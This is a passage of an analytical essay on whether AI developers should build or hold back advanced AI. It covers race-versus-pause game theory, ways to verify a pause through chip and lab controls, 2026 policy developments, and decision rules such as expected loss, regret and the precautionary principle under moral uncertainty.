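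The 41% depends on the errors being independent. If the five always erred together, the chance that at least one builds would be the same as for a single developer, 10%. Real developers are somewhere in between. They hire from the same small field, run similar tests and answer to investors who want similar things. If there is a 5% chance that all five make the same mistake, and enough separate error to bring each developer's total to 10%, the chance that at least one builds is about 27.5%.

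Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also weaken the obvious remedy, which is to decide together. If building required three votes out of five, developers with independent errors would wrongly approve it less than 1% of the time. With fully correlated errors, they would wrongly approve it 10% of the time, as often as one developer would alone, because all five would make the same mistake. A unanimous vote among companies that rely on the same inconclusive tests should therefore offer little reassurance.

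Holding back still lowers the risk in this example, although some people take the curse as a reason to give up because somebody is bound to slip. If a developer has correctly judged that building is wrong, and its four rivals each have an independent 10% chance of error, then h, the chance that all four also hold back, is 0.9^4, or about 66%. If a rival's building carries a 40% risk, holding back gives a total risk of about 14%, against 20% for building. If the errors are correlated, h is higher still, because whatever led one developer to the right answer has probably led the others there too. Commercial pressure lowers h, but the example leaves it out.

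### Two states and a moratorium

An agreement among companies would probably need the backing of the US and Chinese governments. Pessimists think each state would race whatever the other did, although both would prefer that neither raced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the companies. Pessimists can point to Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban.

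*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when a state would do better to pause. Two states each choose once, to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1 because extinction may be worse than victory is good. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has no such risk. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses.

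The paper's formulas can be applied to two equally capable states when the winner takes all (W = 1) and there is little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time, and the win is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average. Racing is therefore worth 0.57 if C is 1 and 0.08 if C is 5. As long as the other state pauses, racing is the better choice until C reaches about 1.6, and pausing is better above that.

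If the other state is racing, pausing looks much worse. The pausing state wins only 18% of the time and remains exposed to the rival's 15% risk. It should pause anyway only if C is above about 8.9. Those two thresholds separate three of the four "strategic worlds" in the paper:

| World | What the states do | C in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | 1.6 to 8.9 |
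| Safe Harmony | Both pause, and neither needs to trust the other | Above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | None |

Subversion occurs only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%, and it will do so unless it fears the consequences enough. In that example, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.0 and 3.7.

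So the prisoner's dilemma describes states that think losing control would be only moderately bad. By the earlier calculation of acceptable risk, someone who would accept at most a 1% risk of catastrophe treats catastrophe as 99 times as bad as success is good. A state with that view would be far above the threshold of 8.9 and would pause by itself, without having to be persuaded to be generous.

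But the governments' decisions depend on how bad they believe it would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived severity is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. These show growing concern up to about 2025, but they are weak evidence that either government would put C above 1.6, let alone 8.9, and opening an institute requires little of a government.

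The 15% figure is also weakly supported. The paper bases it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and on an older survey that reported a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad ones, but it gives no calculation that leads from those figures to 15%. The surveys also estimate the overall chance of disaster, while the 15% is meant to be the chance if a state races. And the model uses the same number to set both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a state gains from it. As a result, lowering the risk of racing to 5% reduces the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to about 5.2, so a safer race oddly makes it easier to justify dropping out.

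The assumption about pausing is a more serious problem for the argument against building. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and then has a perfectly safe superintelligence. If nobody can work out how to make superintelligence safe, the only reward for pausing is that things stay as they are. The model doesn't include how states would value that outcome.

Roussel and colleagues list further limits. Their model has only two states, and adding more would probably narrow the range of conditions in which pausing benefits a state. Each state chooses once, whereas real governments would choose repeatedly. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker and leaves out elections. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 call for a ban. Still, the paper describes several coherent cases in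 which racing is not in a state's interest, and one would be enough to show that states do not always benefit from racing.

### Whether anyone could enforce a pause

In the Trust world, each state will pause if it is confident that the other has paused, so each needs a way to check. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines what that would take. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, monitor hardware for prohibited training, track new chips, and restrict research that would undermine the ban. People could keep using existing AI systems.

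In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which relies on controlling chip production. Three of them, all professors at Berkeley, summarised it in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones, for example chips with a model's learned numbers built into the circuit. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones arrived. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

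The plan depends on only a few companies making the necessary equipment. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. It concludes that nobody can currently run a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because the plant would be too large and complex.

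Cheating with existing chips is the more plausible danger. Anthropic conceded in a June 2026 report that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous. Hahn cites both admissions against a pause in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. William Fithian, a statistician and co-author of the hardwired pause, replies in effect that whether cheating can be hidden depends on its scale. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, he estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A cheat training a similar model would have to run that many chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. The Berkeley authors grant that a small model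 trained on a single computer may be impossible to detect.

Both sides can be right, since they are describing different violations. More worryingly, the two kinds of violation could converge as training comes to need fewer chips. Suppose the number of chips needed for a given model halves every year. A run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 3,000 after five years and about 100 after ten, and an inspector could easily miss 100. A cheat would need more than 100 to go beyond today's models, but a pause that stopped only the hardware would get steadily harder to police.

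That is why some proposals also restrict research, although these restrictions are harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes checks on the code and algorithms that monitored chips run, but notes that these cannot stop progress in secret data centres. To prevent AI systems from doing the forbidden research themselves, inspectors would need to cover virtually all the relevant clusters, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

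AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the technical problems get too much attention. It proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the laboratories, with broad physical access and the right to read company messages and work logs. This could start without years of engineering, and a frontier project would probably be hard to hide from inspectors with that much access. But it works only at laboratories the inspectors know about. It would also give each country's inspectors a close view of the other's most valuable technology, which both countries may refuse to allow.

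The other main evidence is the record of arms treaties, which both sides cite. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that there were five recognised nuclear-armed states when the Non-Proliferation Treaty began, and that four more have acquired the bomb since. It credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to build their own nuclear weapons. For the opposite conclusion, Hunt cites a 1980s nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified.

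Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is a fairly good result if the aim is to keep the number small. But if only the first advanced AI system matters, one violation could be too many, and a treaty with that record would have failed four times. Hunt's 98% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because states can ratify a convention without obeying it. Free Beacon makes a good point about American protection, but explaining why states held back doesn't show that restraint was impossible.

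Hahn has a better objection. He notes that arms control left physics research alone and managed what states deployed, under inspection regimes that took decades to build. An AI pause would have to stop research and development, and much sooner. *AI breakout time*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, is modeled on the former nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep Iran a known length of time away from a weapon so that other countries could react if it broke the terms. The proposal attributes the deal's collapse to political pressures that had little to do with this mechanism. That may be true, but an AI pause would face political pressures as well.

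Grace gives examples of restraint that did not depend on treaties. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement about it. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. These examples undermine the claim that valuable technologies are always pursued. They are weaker evidence about a race between two governments that each fear defeat, and the vaccine ban was probably a harmful mistake. States can also hold back without coordinating if they come to think that building advanced AI is against their own interest, as happens in the Safe Harmony world.

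Restraint gets harder once a dangerous system exists. *The Closing Window* explains that governments would then have to control who runs the system as well as who trains new ones, and that this control would have to cover even small clusters capable of running it. It argues that avoiding the training would be far less burdensome. So restraint might be possible today but become impossible in a few years, partly because of what developers do in the meantime.

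### What companies and governments had done by December 2026

Wesley Holliday, a philosopher who worked on the hardwired pause, thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. His group studied only the case in which the US and China each want to pause if they can be confident that the other is pausing too. The record of 2026 contains only a little evidence of such willingness.

Anthropic called in June for the world's AI laboratories to slow down or pause. Hahn objected that Anthropic had not said what would end the pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier. By the start of December, Amodei was proposing mandatory risk assessments and audits, government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model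 to develop the next one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), relaying an Axios report, White House adviser David Sacks called this regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Sacks may be right about the motive. A company would ask for binding rules whether it wanted to shut out competitors or feared its own products. Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than requests, and Anthropic delayed its flagship less than two weeks after going public. But a six-week delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if the delay had to last for years. The suspicion also lowers h, even if the call is sincere, because rivals and foreign governments who think it is a trick won't answer it.

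President Trump dismissed the September warnings and said the US had to stay ahead of China. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called a consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". Less than two weeks later the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He also said they would keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

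*The problem with slowing down AI*, in The Times of Israel, reports that Amodei has ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The arrangements Bessent described are only talks about testing and a way to raise the alarm. They do not require testing or limit what either country may build. In June the historian Niall Ferguson, at Stanford's Hoover Institution, had seen little sign of an AI arms control agreement (Ferguson, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*), and these talks do not amount to one.

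In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* treats this as evidence against a pause, because Anthropic said that users could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. That suggests stopping one company achieves little. But the suspension also shows that a government can halt a leading developer by order, which is a large part of what a national pause would require.

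Elections may change what the US government wants. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. It adds that it is unclear how lawmakers will respond, and that some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers. A developer that assigns zero probability to restraint has to be certain that none of this will lead to restraint in Washington or Beijing.

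## Weighing the options when credence is divided

Someone who has some credence in each of the three replies can still compare building with holding back by writing down, for each reply, what would be lost under each option if that reply were correct.

### A table of losses

The numbers below are only illustrative. Each loss is a share of the value at stake, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| Case | Credence | Loss from building | Loss from holding back |
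|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate wrong | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Bar wrong | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Restraint infeasible | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| No premise wrong | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Building carries a 20% chance of losing everything if the risk estimate is right, which explains the 0.20 in three of the rows, but only a 1% chance if the estimate is wrong. Holding back means losing the system's benefits, such as new medicines, and this loss is normally 0.02. If the bar is wrong, those benefits matter far more than the strict standard implies, and the loss is 0.25. If restraint is infeasible, a slightly less careful rival builds instead, with a 22% chance of catastrophe.

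In each row of the table, at most one premise fails. In practice, several could fail together. For example, the risk might be low and the safety standard too strict, or the standard might be too strict and the rival unstoppable. A full table would need eight rows, but four are enough to show how the calculation works.

The expected loss is 0.143 for building (0.003 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.06) and 0.106 for holding back (0.006 + 0.05 + 0.044 + 0.006), so holding back is the better choice. Building has the lower loss in three of the four cases, which together have 70% of the credence, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. If no premise is wrong, building has the higher loss by 0.18.

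Picking whichever option is most likely to be right, which here would be building, ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reject this rule, which they call "My Favorite Option", for that reason in *Moral Uncertainty*. In one of their examples, someone is 51% sure that an act is fine and the alternative slightly wrong, and 49% sure that the act is gravely wrong and the alternative fine. Following the rule would mean going ahead with the act, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider reckless.

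Acting on the single most probable case works even less well. In the table, "risk estimate wrong" and "no premise wrong" tie at 0.3, but merging the bar and restraint rows into one called "the builder is right for some other reason" would make that the most probable case, at 0.4. MacAskill and colleagues raise the same objection to following one's favourite moral theory, because the favourite can change when a person notices that it was really two similar theories.

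On these figures, someone should hold back if they give the argument against building more than about a 12% chance of being sound, and build if they give it less. This assumes that the other three credences stay in the proportion 3:2:2. Building is then better than holding back by about 0.024 on average when some premise is wrong, and worse by 0.18 when none is, so the two options are equally good when the credence in "no premise wrong" is 0.024/(0.024 + 0.18), or about 12%.

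But the answer also depends heavily on the losses. Suppose the loss from going without the system if the bar is wrong is 0.60 rather than 0.25, perhaps because many people now alive would die of diseases the system could have cured. The expected loss from holding back then rises to 0.176, while the expected loss from building stays at 0.143, so building is better. Building becomes the better option once the loss from going without the system passes about 0.44. At 0.60, the break-even credence in "no premise wrong" is about 41% instead of 12%. Two people with the same doubts about the argument could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about one number in the table.

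### Adding a revised standard

The developer could also revise the standard. Suppose the original figures apply again, and the new test passes a safe system 80% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. A system counts as safe here if the risk estimate is wrong, and as dangerous in the other three cases.

The loss in each case is then a weighted average of the two columns. If the risk estimate is wrong, the developer builds 80% of the time and holds back 20% of the time, so it loses 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.012. In the other cases it builds only 30% of the time, and it loses 0.235 if the bar is wrong, 0.214 if restraint is infeasible and 0.074 if no premise is wrong. The overall expected loss is about 0.116, which is lower than for building but higher than for holding back.

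Revising does badly here because launching a safe system gains so little. It is only 0.01 better than holding the system back, the developer has only 30% credence that its system is safe, and the test would pass only 80% of safe systems. Multiplying these gives an expected gain of 0.0024. A test that passed every dangerous system would add 0.04 to the expected loss, even after allowing for the cases where building is the better choice anyway. So revising is better than holding back only if the test passes fewer than 6% (0.0024/0.04) of dangerous systems.

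Passing more of the safe systems barely helps. A test that passed all of them would still have to pass fewer than 7.5% of the dangerous ones, and even a perfect test would only reduce the expected loss to 0.103. On these figures, developers who revise a standard should focus on how many dangerous systems the new one lets through, though they often emphasize how many harmless systems the old one would have blocked.

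For someone who puts the bar-wrong figure at 0.60, however, this revised standard has an expected loss of about 0.165, between the other two options, and passing more dangerous systems would lower that loss. Such a person wants a higher limit on acceptable risk rather than a better test of danger, because they would launch the system even if they knew it was dangerous.

### Adding up losses from different moral views

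The bar-wrong row is harder to defend than the others. We could in principle measure how dangerous a system is, and events could show whether a rival would have gone ahead. But the 0.25 in that row represents how bad it would be to go without the system if a more permissive moral view were correct. The expected loss adds this to figures from a stricter moral view, as if both were on the same scale.

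MacAskill and colleagues defend sums of this kind. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option, according to a given moral view. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, they multiply its choiceworthiness on each view by the credence in that view, then add the results. They argue that people who are unsure which view is correct should choose the option with the highest total, at least when the views are comparable. Expected loss works the same way, except that the best option has the lowest total.

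Their main argument is that moral uncertainty is like other uncertainty. You can give a moral claim a 20% chance of being true, even though such claims are supposed to be either necessarily true or necessarily false, just as you can with a claim in arithmetic. If you haven't worked out the 1,000th digit of π, you should be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it's a 7.

They also imagine a woman called Sophie who would never eat a person and isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat. Developers are often in Sophie's position, since a complaint about the safety standard can turn out to be a complaint about the risk estimate.

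The usual objection is that moral views share no common unit. Within one view, one loss can be ten times as bad as another. But doubling all the view's numbers would leave every such ratio unchanged, so the size of its unit is arbitrary. Given two views, nothing in either determines how many of its units equal one of the other's. Adding their numbers together would be like adding prices in two currencies without an exchange rate.

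MacAskill and colleagues reply that this objection would also rule out comparisons between moral views that people make all the time. Everyone understands the claim that killing animals is far worse if animals have rights, and that claim compares two moral views. Such comparisons are easiest when the views differ on a single issue. For example, one view might count only people alive today, while another also counts everyone who might live later. Since both views agree about harms to people alive today, those harms can serve as the common unit.

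This can reverse the answer. In the version of the table where holding back loses 0.60 if the bar is wrong, suppose the permissive view counts only people alive today. Going without the system loses 0.60 of the value at stake on the permissive view and 0.02 on the strict one. If both figures describe the same harm to the same living people, the value at stake must be 30 times larger on the strict view. In the strict view's unit, the losses if the bar is wrong fall from 0.20 to about 0.007 for building and from 0.60 to 0.02 for holding back. The conversion changes the expected loss from 0.143 to 0.104 for building and from 0.176 to 0.060 for holding back, so holding back becomes the better option.

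Setting the value at stake to 1 on every view fixed an exchange rate between the views, so it was not neutral. MacAskill and colleagues object to rules that make every view's total equal. In their example, one view values only humans and another also values animals. If the totals must be equal, 100 humans can end up worth only a fifth as much on the second view as on the first. But people who come to care about animals don't normally care less about humans as a result.

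Equal totals make more sense if, for example, the permissive view agrees with the strict view about how bad a catastrophe would be but gives far more weight to patients who die waiting for a cure. Then the original conversion is fine, and building is better at 0.60. Someone who can't decide which comparison is right can split their credence between the two. At 0.60, building is then better only if they put more than about 57% on the comparison with equal totals.

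Using shared values to set the exchange rate between views has a drawback too, because a view with a lot at stake can outweigh the others even if it is very unlikely to be true. *Moral Uncertainty* quotes an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, a person should support the policy unless they are over 99.9999999916% sure that only the average matters. Hedden thinks no choice of unit solves this. MacAskill and colleagues answer that such examples show at most that some pairs of views cannot be compared, so the easy comparisons still hold.

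For pairs of views that can't be compared, they propose "variance voting", which rescales each view's numbers until they are equally spread out. In the simplest application, with only two options, this amounts to a vote weighted by credence. The strict view has 80% of the credence in the table and favours holding back, so holding back wins whether the permissive figure is 0.25 or 0.60. But this ignores how much each view has at stake, which was the reason for not just following the majority of the credence. Variance voting seems better kept as a last resort, since anyone who says the bar is wrong can usually explain what the strict view gets wrong, and the explanation often supplies an exchange rate between the two views.

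### Deciding without probabilities

Some people will regard the credences in the table as made up and prefer to choose without any. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out the standard ways to do this, though it is mainly about decisions with missing data. The first step is to discard any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. That doesn't help here, because building is better in three cases and holding back is better in one.

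Two well-known rules are left. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the worst-case rule, usually called maximin, which selects the option whose worst case is least bad. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and proposed minimising the largest regret instead. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the case that proves true. If L(a, s) is the loss from option a in case s, the two rules compare these quantities and choose the option with the smaller one:

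- largest loss of a = the maximum, over all cases s, of L(a, s)
- largest regret of a = the maximum, over all cases s, of L(a, s) minus the smallest loss any option has in s

On the original figures, the worst case is 0.20 for building and 0.25 for holding back, so the worst-case rule favours building. The regrets are:

| Case | Regret from building | Regret from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate wrong | 0 | 0.01 |
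| Bar wrong | 0 | 0.05 |
| Restraint infeasible | 0 | 0.02 |
| No premise wrong | 0.18 | 0 |

The largest regret is 0.18 for building and 0.05 for holding back, so the regret rule favours holding back.

Strangely, the more pessimistic rule favours building. This is because the worst case for holding back is one where building would also have gone badly. A developer who holds back and had the wrong bar loses 0.25, but would have lost 0.20 by building, so holding back added only 0.05 to the loss. The worst-case rule takes no account of this, or of how much loss holding back could prevent if no premise is wrong. Under the rule, losing 0.20 by building in that case is no worse than losing 0.20 where holding back wouldn't have helped.

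The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a similar example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, or the lake might recover or die regardless. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson counts the death of the lake as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as 5. The worst case is a loss of 17 with the chemical and 12 without it, so leaving the lake alone is better under the worst-case rule. The largest regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it, so adding the chemical is better under the regret rule. As with the AI developer, the result of the worst-case rule depends on a case in which disaster happens whatever anyone does.

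Hansson thinks leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice, because precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Chisholm and Clarke, also cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to benefits that people forgo. Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory doesn't make one rule more intelligent than another. The regret rule seems better suited to this choice, since a developer can only affect the part of a loss that depends on its decision. But it is just as sensitive to the disputed number. If holding back leads to a loss of 0.60 when the bar is wrong, its largest regret is 0.40, and the regret rule also favours building.

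Both rules still depend on probabilities, because the 0.20 in the table stands for a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the developer lists actual outcomes instead, the worst outcome of building is a catastrophe, and so is the worst outcome of holding back, because a rival might cause one. The worst-case rule then gives a tie, as does the regret rule, since either developer's system might fail where the other's would have been safe.

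There are less drastic ways to be pessimistic. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad scenarios. One is that we can't give them sharp probabilities, and so should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is that worse scenarios deserve more attention whether or not we can give them sharp probabilities.

Someone persuaded by the first reason can still use probabilities. They might say only that their credence in "no premise wrong" is between 5% and 50%, with the other credences in their usual proportion. Within that range, the highest expected loss is 0.159 for building, at 50%, and 0.137 for holding back, at 5%. This milder pessimist therefore holds back, while the plain worst-case rule applied to the same table favors building.

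### The precautionary principle

Many people would say that the calculation is unnecessary, because it is better to be safe than sorry. The precautionary principle formalizes this thought, and it has several versions. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. A statement from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

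The Rio version would stop a developer from dropping a safeguard merely because its tests are in the grey zone. It wouldn't settle whether to build, because somebody still has to decide whether holding back is cost-effective. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has called weak versions like this trivial, arguing that everyone already accepts them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether everyone does, since people have often cited a lack of proof to argue against regulating things that turned out to be harmful.

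The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has a more precise version, which the encyclopedia also describes. He recommends the worst-case rule, but only under four conditions that he adapts from John Rawls:

- Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or their knowledge is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have unacceptable outcomes.
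- The threats are realistic.

The choice about advanced AI meets the condition on likelihoods fairly easily, because well-informed people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 100. The threat also seems realistic enough, because many researchers take it seriously.

The dispute over the bar is about whether the gains matter. On the strict view, going without the system loses 0.02, which a careful person could accept. On a permissive view, the loss is 0.25 or 0.60, which might include the deaths of a great many patients. Some defenders of precaution take the condition to mean that no gain can outweigh certain terrible outcomes, but anyone who accepts that about catastrophe has already decided that the bar is right.

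Building advanced AI could lead to an unacceptable outcome. But the cautious option must also guarantee a minimally acceptable outcome, and holding back does that only if no rival can go ahead.

Under Gardiner's principle, a person who doubts only the risk estimate should hold back. They need just two rows of the table, "risk estimate wrong" and "no premise wrong". Across those rows, the worst case is 0.20 for building and 0.02 for holding back, so they don't need exact credences. For someone who also doubts the bar or restraint, the principle's conditions aren't met. They have to compare the losses instead of using the worst-case rule as a shortcut, but this doesn't by itself permit them to build.

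Gardiner found the same pattern in climate policy, where he thinks people mostly argue about whether his conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable. *There is no core to precaution* disputes the principle itself, arguing that no single decision rule captures precaution and that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions better. If that is right, a developer could still have good precautionary reasons to hold back when Gardiner's conditions fail, but those reasons would not come from his rule.

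*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) raises a more basic objection to strong versions of the principle, arguing that they lead "in no direction at all" because there are risks on every side. A strong principle forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Building advanced AI fails that test. Holding back also fails, because it might leave patients without a cure or let a more reckless developer build advanced AI first. A revised standard might pass a dangerous system. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid all three options.

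In his view, people don't notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on something new, so a death caused by a new technology troubles them more than a death it could have prevented. They also worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger. These tendencies are a reason to check whether the 0.02 assigned to holding back is too low, but they aren't evidence that the 0.20 assigned to building is too high, since an unfamiliar danger can still be large.

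Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein is attacking a version hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The table supports them in one case and Sunstein in two. If no premise is wrong, building loses ten times as much as holding back, so a principle of avoiding the greater danger gives good guidance. If the bar is wrong or restraint is infeasible, the losses are of similar size and the principle is little use. Sunstein himself accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify heavy spending to prevent it. He asks for a wide view of the risks, and a table with a column for each option is one way to get it.

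### Tiny probabilities of disaster

Comparing expected losses is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which someone wins the argument by claiming a large enough harm. For example, the table could include a row with a credence of one in ten million, in which building destroys a future worth ten million times the value at stake. That row alone would add 1 to the expected loss from building, about seven times as much as all the other rows together.

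Capping losses at 1, as the original table does, removes the problem, because a chance of one in ten million can then add at most 0.0000001. But a cap is a claim about value, and MacAskill and colleagues point out that it can make a decision depend on irrelevant facts about the past and leads to bizarre advice when things are already close to the limit.

They discuss a moral version of the problem, in which a man called Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should, but he has 1% credence in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. If that wrong is represented as an infinite loss, his expected loss from lying is infinite. But he presumably also has some tiny credence in a view on which failing to save lives is infinitely wrong. Both options then have infinite expected losses, so he can't choose between them by comparing expected losses.

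One reply is to accept the result and let a view with tiny credence determine the choice, but if there are infinite losses on both sides, the calculation gives no result. Another is to give such views a credence of exactly zero. MacAskill and colleagues reject this as overconfident, because it would mean that no evidence could ever change Doug's mind. Their main answer is that people who are unsure only about facts face the same problem, since there is some chance that an infinitely good heaven exists, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. This leaves a developer who is worried about tiny probabilities with little guidance.

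Most defenders of precaution restrict it to realistic threats. Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, says this is the one thing all scholars of the principle seem to agree on. Gardiner makes it one of his conditions. It is harder to say what counts as realistic. David Resnik, another defender of the principle, asks for scientific arguments that make a threat plausible, such as precedents, analogies or an explanation of how it would happen. A numerical cut-off would be simpler, but a developer could get under it by dividing a project into small enough steps.

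It also helps to apply the same standard to both options. Someone who objects to building because of a one-in-ten-million chance that it ruins the distant future should also count the chance that holding back leaves people unable to stop some natural disaster. Without evidence about either chance, there is no reason to base the decision on only one.

In the original table, the case for holding back requires about 12% credence that no premise is wrong, so it doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. At 1% credence, the expected loss would be 0.119 for building and 0.142 for holding back, so a developer that was 99% sure the argument failed somewhere should build. Even in the version where 30 times as much is at stake on the strict view as on the permissive one, the break-even credence is about 7%.

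## Irreversible error and the value of waiting

The loss table treated building and holding back as final choices. In practice, a developer that holds back this year can still build next year, but nobody can choose again after a launch that causes an irreversible catastrophe. Many people who favour delay rely on the asymmetry claim that people can end a mistaken delay but not undo a mistaken launch.

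The table already counts a catastrophe as the loss of everything at stake, so giving it extra weight for being permanent would count the same harm twice. But the table leaves out the value of waiting, which is the value of being able to decide again when more is known.

### What a later decision is worth

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying wild land. A government can put off damming a valley, but once it floods the valley it can't get the old one back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that this should affect what the government does now. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) summarises the result, which is that someone considering an all-or-nothing investment should delay it if the benefits are uncertain, the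 step is irreversible and they might learn more, even when waiting has a cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, says ordinary business investment is similar, because a firm usually can't get its money back but can often wait for news about prices and costs.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a launch has either a 1% or a 39% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the developer thinks these equally likely. Success is worth 1, catastrophe 0, and never building 0.70. Waiting one period reduces the value of the outcome by 0.02 but tells the developer which risk is correct.

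| Option | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 39% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Never build | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wait, then choose | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.825 |

Waiting is better than either option in the first two rows. A developer that considers only those two will build, since 0.80 is more than 0.70. If it waits instead and the risk turns out to be 1%, it still builds, a little late. If the risk turns out to be 39%, it leaves the system unbuilt and gets 0.70 instead of 0.61, less what it loses by waiting.

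Before subtracting the loss from delay, waiting is worth 0.845, so it is worthwhile if that loss is less than 0.045. All of the gain comes from the case where the risk is 39%, which has a probability of one half and in which knowing the risk adds 0.09. If there is only a 50% chance of learning anything, the loss must be less than 0.0225, so waiting is barely worthwhile when the loss is 0.02.

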